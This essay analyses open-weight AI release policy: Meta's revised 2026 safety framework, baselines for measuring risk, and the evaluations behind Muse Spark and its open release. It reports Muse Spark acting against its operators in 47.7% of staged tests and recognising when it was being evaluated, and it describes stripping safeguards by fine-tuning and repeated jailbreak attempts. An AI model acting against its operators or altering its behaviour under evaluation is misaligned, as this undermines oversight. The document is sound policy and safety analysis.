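In a 2024 interview, TIME put the main objection to LeCun, that attackers may gain more from AI than defenders do. LeCun had compared good AI to the police, and the interviewer replied that the police have a monopoly on force, which they would lose if everyone had open models. LeCun answered that many Americans already own powerful weapons, but this does little to show that such wide access is safe.

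The balance differs by type of harm. In software, a defender who finds a flaw can repair it, but users have to install the repair. Epoch AI reported in an October 2026 article, listed in its *Open-weight models*, that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. A defender with more computing power can therefore find a flaw first and still leave users exposed. Biological defence is slower still, because people have to develop, test and distribute vaccines and treatments. Zuckerberg's own proposals for biology rely largely on controlling dangerous materials and approving medicines faster.

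His argument also depends on defenders having an advantage over everyone else. He expects them to have more computing power and sometimes "more advanced models as well", and he wants laboratories to give governments early versions of new models so they can secure critical systems. This head start would reduce the danger of release, but it is an exception to the idea that equal access produces safety.

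The case for wide access does not necessarily support releasing open weights. Meta plans to reach billions of people through free and paid services that it runs itself, and a hosted service can make a powerful model available to everyone while the company can still withdraw it. Open weights also make users independent of the company, which matters if the worry is that a few firms will control AI. They allow outside scrutiny too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that researchers can check a company's claims about an open model and that some research into how models work requires the weights. Yet vetted researchers could do much of this before a public release, when the developer can still act on what they find.

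This premise is also in tension with the one about other developers. If rivals' open models already give attackers everything that Meta's new model would, they also give defenders and researchers much the same tools. Measured against those models, Meta's release adds less safety benefit as well as less risk. Meta can still claim benefits that its rivals' models lack, such as American origin or lower cost, but it cannot credit one more model with the whole value of open AI.

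Nobody has measured the overall balance between attack and defence well enough to settle the question. AISI, as quoted by The Decoder, describes open weights as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" but wants governments and developers to balance that risk against benefits such as privacy and lower cost. Because a release is permanent, a developer cannot undo the mistake of publishing a model it should have withheld. If it wrongly withholds a model, it can publish it a few months later, although the delay may do considerable harm, as Zuckerberg argues.

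### Proposals that combine the two baselines

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 comparison of fixed and marginal baselines favors neither. A fixed baseline gives consistent limits but ignores changes in the world, including those unrelated to AI. A marginal baseline follows those changes but permits risk creep, in which small increases add up to a high total risk. The Forum suggests, as one option, that developers keep their safety standards at least as strict as those of the industry as a whole and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would discourage developers from falling below the industry average, but standards could still decline across the industry.

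Another approach, similar to Google DeepMind's, uses one baseline to measure a model's risk and the other to decide on safeguards. According to the Forum, Anthropic in mid-2025 measured the initial risk of its models against the world of 2023, and considered rivals only when deciding whether to relax its required safeguards.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which the Forum summarises, sets conditions for a similar adjustment. If a rival releases a system with similar dangerous capabilities and weaker protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first establish that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

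The announcement lets outsiders see when competition has lowered a standard. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's is a weaker constraint for open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave Z.AI's GLM-5.2 a set of hazardous hacking and biology tasks and that the model refused none of them. Almost any safeguard is stronger than that, and users can remove most safeguards from an open-weight model anyway. That leaves the condition about overall risk as the main constraint, but a series of adjustments could each meet it while the total risk rises.

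Concordia AI and Z.AI try to address that accumulation in their November 2026 framework. They compare a model with existing tools and closed models, but also test what a skilled attacker could get it to do by altering the weights. They recommend retesting whenever the training, tools or release method changes materially, and periodically reviewing whether the cumulative growth in capabilities calls for a different threshold. They also allow steps between full release and refusal. Z.AI took such steps with GLM-5.3, giving it first to vetted security partners and publishing the weights only after safety evaluations.

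Their limits on unacceptable outcomes, which they call red lines, do not depend on what competitors have released. Whether a model crosses one depends on its capabilities, who could use it and where, and how well society could withstand the harm. But the amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified evaluation. As the best closed models improve, a model that needs only simplified evaluation may be more dangerous than one that needed an audit a year earlier. The periodic review could catch this if it compared models with those available on a fixed date, but the two organisations do not specify a date or how often the review should take place.

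## How Meta changed the test in 2026 and what it then released

Meta replaced its 2025 framework on 7 April 2026, a day before it announced Muse Spark, its first new AI model in a year. The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, ends with a change log of the main revisions. Rival models now have less influence on how dangerous Meta considers its own models, but a dangerous rating has milder consequences than before.

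| Clause | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Would the model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario (critical) or give "significant uplift" towards one (high)? | Could the model "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario? |
| Net new | Nobody can achieve the outcome with existing tools and resources | Nobody can achieve it with existing tools and resources "without access to general-purpose AI" |
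| Control group in uplift studies | Has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models | Unchanged |
| Response to critical risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| Response to high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Models covered | Defined by comparison with the most advanced models | Defined by dangerous capabilities, or by training with at least 10^26 computing operations |

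### A material factor instead of a unique one

Under the 2025 test, a model could avoid the critical level if attackers had another model to use instead. The 2026 test depends mainly on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome. If a group plans an attack with Meta's model, that model is a material factor even if a rival's model would have worked just as well.

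Meta kept the old phrase "uniquely enable" in part of the critical threshold. A model is critical if it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario while in development, for example because someone steals the weights. It is also critical if its deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the deployment it plans. Meta still describes a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor", but it has dropped the explanation that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. That explanation was the best support for the lenient reading of the 2025 text.

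Meta gives no general numerical definition of "material", but it does set figures for some tests. In cybersecurity, evaluators start with simple hacking puzzles and allow ten attempts at each. A model that solves fewer than 75% in every category is rated moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until evaluators have run harder tests. A complete break-in to a simulated corporate network without triggering the standard alarms, for example, would confirm the high rating. These figures stay the same even if a competitor releases a better model.

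The new definition of frontier AI also depends less on how advanced competitors' models are. It covers any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and any model likely to be as advanced as one Meta has already found capable of contributing to a catastrophe. A new Meta model can therefore fall under the framework even if competitors' models are far ahead.

### Two baselines in one document

Under Meta's 2025 test, a rival's release could disqualify an outcome from the list because the outcome was no longer net new. The revised criterion prevents this by leaving general-purpose AI out of the comparison. The baseline is now nearly fixed, though it will still change as laboratory equipment and ordinary hacking software improve.

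The cyber scenarios follow the same approach, describing attacks that cost much less, or take much less time, than would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". This wording is a drafting slip, because the appendix defines frontier AI as a model that Meta itself is developing. Read literally, the phrase would leave competitors' models in the baseline, but Meta probably means the world without any such systems.

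Uplift studies still use a moving baseline. In the earlier example, Meta reassesses its model in June, after a rival has published an equally capable one. The outcome now stays on the list, and Meta's model would be a material factor in any attack that used it, which points to a high rating. But an uplift study would point to a moderate rating, because the control group would have the rival's model and the study would find no gain. Meta gives no rule for choosing between the two ratings. Uplift studies are only one of several kinds of evidence in the framework, so evaluators can avoid the conflict by relying on tests of what the model can do by itself.

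### Milder consequences

Under the 2025 framework, adequate safeguards could already lift both the "stop" and "do not release" restrictions, so the change in substance is smaller than the much more permissive wording of the new labels implies. Meta still requires safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower before deployment.

In 2025, a critical rating halted development until Meta found a reason to resume, whereas in 2026 Meta plans to continue development if it can define, implement and validate safeguards. Access limits are also looser. The 2025 text restricted a high-risk model to a core research team, while Meta now promises "heightened access controls" without naming a group.

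A model can meet the critical threshold because Meta cannot mitigate its risk in the planned deployment, yet the prescribed response is to proceed with mitigations. The sensible reading is that Meta must choose a different deployment, usually one that keeps the weights on its own servers.

Meta has at least specified who makes the decisions, which assessors found unclear in 2025. The Chief AI Officer, currently Alexandr Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Wang also oversees the whole evaluation process, so he is responsible for both measuring the risk and accepting it.

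The revision adds a third risk area, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain control. Meta tracks two ways this could happen: losing the ability either to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it in use.

### What Meta must test before it publishes weights

For an open release, Meta now commits to considering attackers who can retrain the model, and to training the model in the dangerous field to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. Wallace and colleagues did something similar with gpt-oss. This is stricter than how Meta assessed its own Code World Model, which it did not retrain in this way.

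The rules on safeguards fit open weights less well. Meta wants evidence that a model above moderate risk reliably refuses dangerous requests. Its example uses BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts on dangerous biology written by the non-profit SecureBio. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time under normal conditions and at least 40% of the time under each of several typical attacks. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise them for riskier deployments.

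An attack that just met the 40% target would still get answers to 60% of the dangerous questions. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried three times would be refused every time in only about 6% of cases (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). An attacker running the model on a private computer can keep trying without risking a ban.

Both targets concern prompts, but the policy report *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users of a downloaded model can also bypass its safeguards by fine-tuning it. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, such fine-tuning takes little expertise or money, and thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed are already on Hugging Face. An attacker with no technical skill can download one.

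Refusal training still has some value in an open model. It stops people who make harmful requests to the original version, and it protects the copies that cloud companies run for their customers. That may reduce casual attempts at misuse, but it does little to limit what a determined attacker can get from the model. To count refusals as a reason to lower an open model's rating, Meta would have to show that they survive retraining, and its framework gives no target for that.

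The alternative is to make sure the model never learns the dangerous ability, so that retraining can't unlock it. A developer could check this by trying to train the model to have the ability and measuring the result. Bengio and Hadfield-Menell, in a paper on 16 unsolved problems with open-weight models, write that there is still little research on safety tools designed for such models. Until that research advances, most models that are high-risk before safeguards would stay closed under a strict reading of Meta's rule.

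### Muse Spark: high risk before safeguards, and closed

Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, which *Life After Llama* (2026) describes as a turn away from the company's open-weight strategy. Twenty days after announcing the model, Meta published its assessment, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. According to the report, the model likely reached high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and moderate or lower risk once they were in place.

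The high rating rested partly on 44 tasks that Meta and outside experts had designed around the bottlenecks that normally stop an attacker, such as producing an agent or planning its use. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and an answer that earned at least half the points counted as "possibly enabling". Evaluators used a version of Muse Spark with most of its refusals removed and compared it with three unnamed open-weight models. The strongest of these performed about as well as Muse Spark:

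| Tasks on which answers were at least possibly enabling | Muse Spark | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

Muse Spark's rating is the clearest evidence that the revision changed how Meta judges a model. Under the 2025 wording, Muse Spark's results would have supported a moderate rating. Anyone could already download a model that gave about as much help, so Muse Spark enabled little that was unique, and an uplift study that gave the control group the downloadable model might have found no gain. But Meta focused mainly on "absolute performance" and rated Muse Spark high because it could not rule out a substantial contribution.

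The comparison is rough because the task sets are so small that a difference of one or two tasks means little, and because the best open-weight model graded all the answers, including its own. None of the models had access to tools or the internet, so the scores probably understate what a full product could do. But the high rating does not depend on the exact ranking, and a separate group of specialists who reviewed some of Muse Spark's answers agreed that the model could lower the barriers for attackers.

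The evidence for the safeguards comes from tests of Meta AI, the finished product, rather than of the model alone. Meta AI refused 98% of the BioTIER prompts, against a target of 80%, and between about 93% and 99% under five standard attacks, against a target of 40%. The attacks were fixed templates that did not adapt to the model's answers. Meta also relied on systems that deter persistent misuse and track suspicious behaviour over time, which work only while people use the model through Meta. It did not assess hostile retraining because users had no access to the weights. The moderate rating therefore applies to the hosted service and cannot be assumed to hold for an open release.

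Two outside groups tested this closed model. The security company Irregular used both isolated hacking tasks and longer scenarios, as described in its *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Meta reports that Muse Spark solved 70% of the isolated tasks but none of ten complete attacks on networks, in either Meta's own or independent tests, which supports the moderate rating for cyber risk. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

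One loss-of-control result came close to the framework's example limit of 50%. In staged situations that tempt a model to act against its operators, Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Meta judged the overall risk moderate or lower because the model lacked the skills to evade monitoring reliably.

In October, Wang explained that Meta does not usually open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg). The security reason fits the April assessment, but performance has no obvious connection with catastrophic risk. His explanation therefore does not show that Meta kept Muse Spark closed solely because of the framework.

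### From Glimmer to Muse Spark Open

Meta first extended its closed model, Muse Spark. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, dated 3 June 2026, concludes that the existing safeguards were adequate for a new version called Contemplating. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, the company opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API in July, again after assessing it under the April framework.

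Mixpeek's *Muse Spark* dates the release of the first open Muse model, Muse Glimmer, to 10 August. It is a 30-billion-weight model derived from Muse Spark and released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*, it can run on consumer hardware without a network connection.

When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it planned to open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 15 October it instead published Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-weight version of its August model, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta kept its newer and more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed.

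Meta had run Muse Spark 1.2 as a hosted product for 71 days before releasing an open-weight version. A delay like this gives a company time to notice misuse and defenders time to prepare. It also makes the marginal risk look smaller, because competitors have had longer to publish comparable models. But a company learns little from watching people use a filtered service about what they could do after retraining the model.

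Meta judged the open model under a third document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It referred readers to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Meta did not say in the announcement whether the model passed because it lacked dangerous abilities, because its safeguards were strong enough, or because other open models already offered the same help.

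It would be surprising if the open version had no dangerous abilities, because the April model was already high-risk before safeguards and Meta improved it twice before building this one. Meta could have removed some knowledge of biology or chemistry, but the only safety change it mentions in the announcement is additional training.

Meta puts most emphasis on that training and on "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". Its PyTorch team, which maintains widely used software for building AI, writes in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that the extra training makes the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". The added robustness compensates for the filters that a downloaded model lacks, but it does not show that the model's refusals survive retraining. The same post announces support, from the day of release, for software that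 lets developers retrain the model. Developers could retrain it without this support, but the support makes both useful changes and the removal of safeguards easier.

Meta's easiest argument might have been a comparison with other open models, since one of them had roughly matched Muse Spark on the weapons tasks in April, but the announcement did not make that argument. The comparison in its headline is about capability. Calling the model the most capable American one suggests that it adds something to what American developers had already released, though Chinese models might narrow or eliminate that difference, depending on the task.

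Meta also says Muse Spark Open is the first model in its class to run on a desktop, using two linked Mac Studio computers. It could therefore add risk by reaching more people, even if it gives each of them no more help than before.

The full report's timing is a weakness regardless of its contents. Meta also published its evidence on the April model about three weeks late, but it could still have withdrawn that model if outsiders had found a serious mistake.

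Wang has defended open models on strategic grounds. Kitson reports that he expects open-source AI to dominate, wants its centre to remain in the United States, and welcomes its adoption by Chinese developers. Five weeks after the release, he also warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he found it hard to imagine humanity controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems keep building better successors, and that he urged the industry to leave its "default path". If a model became dangerous in this way, Meta could shut it down on its own servers, but could not shut down other people's copies if it had published the weights.
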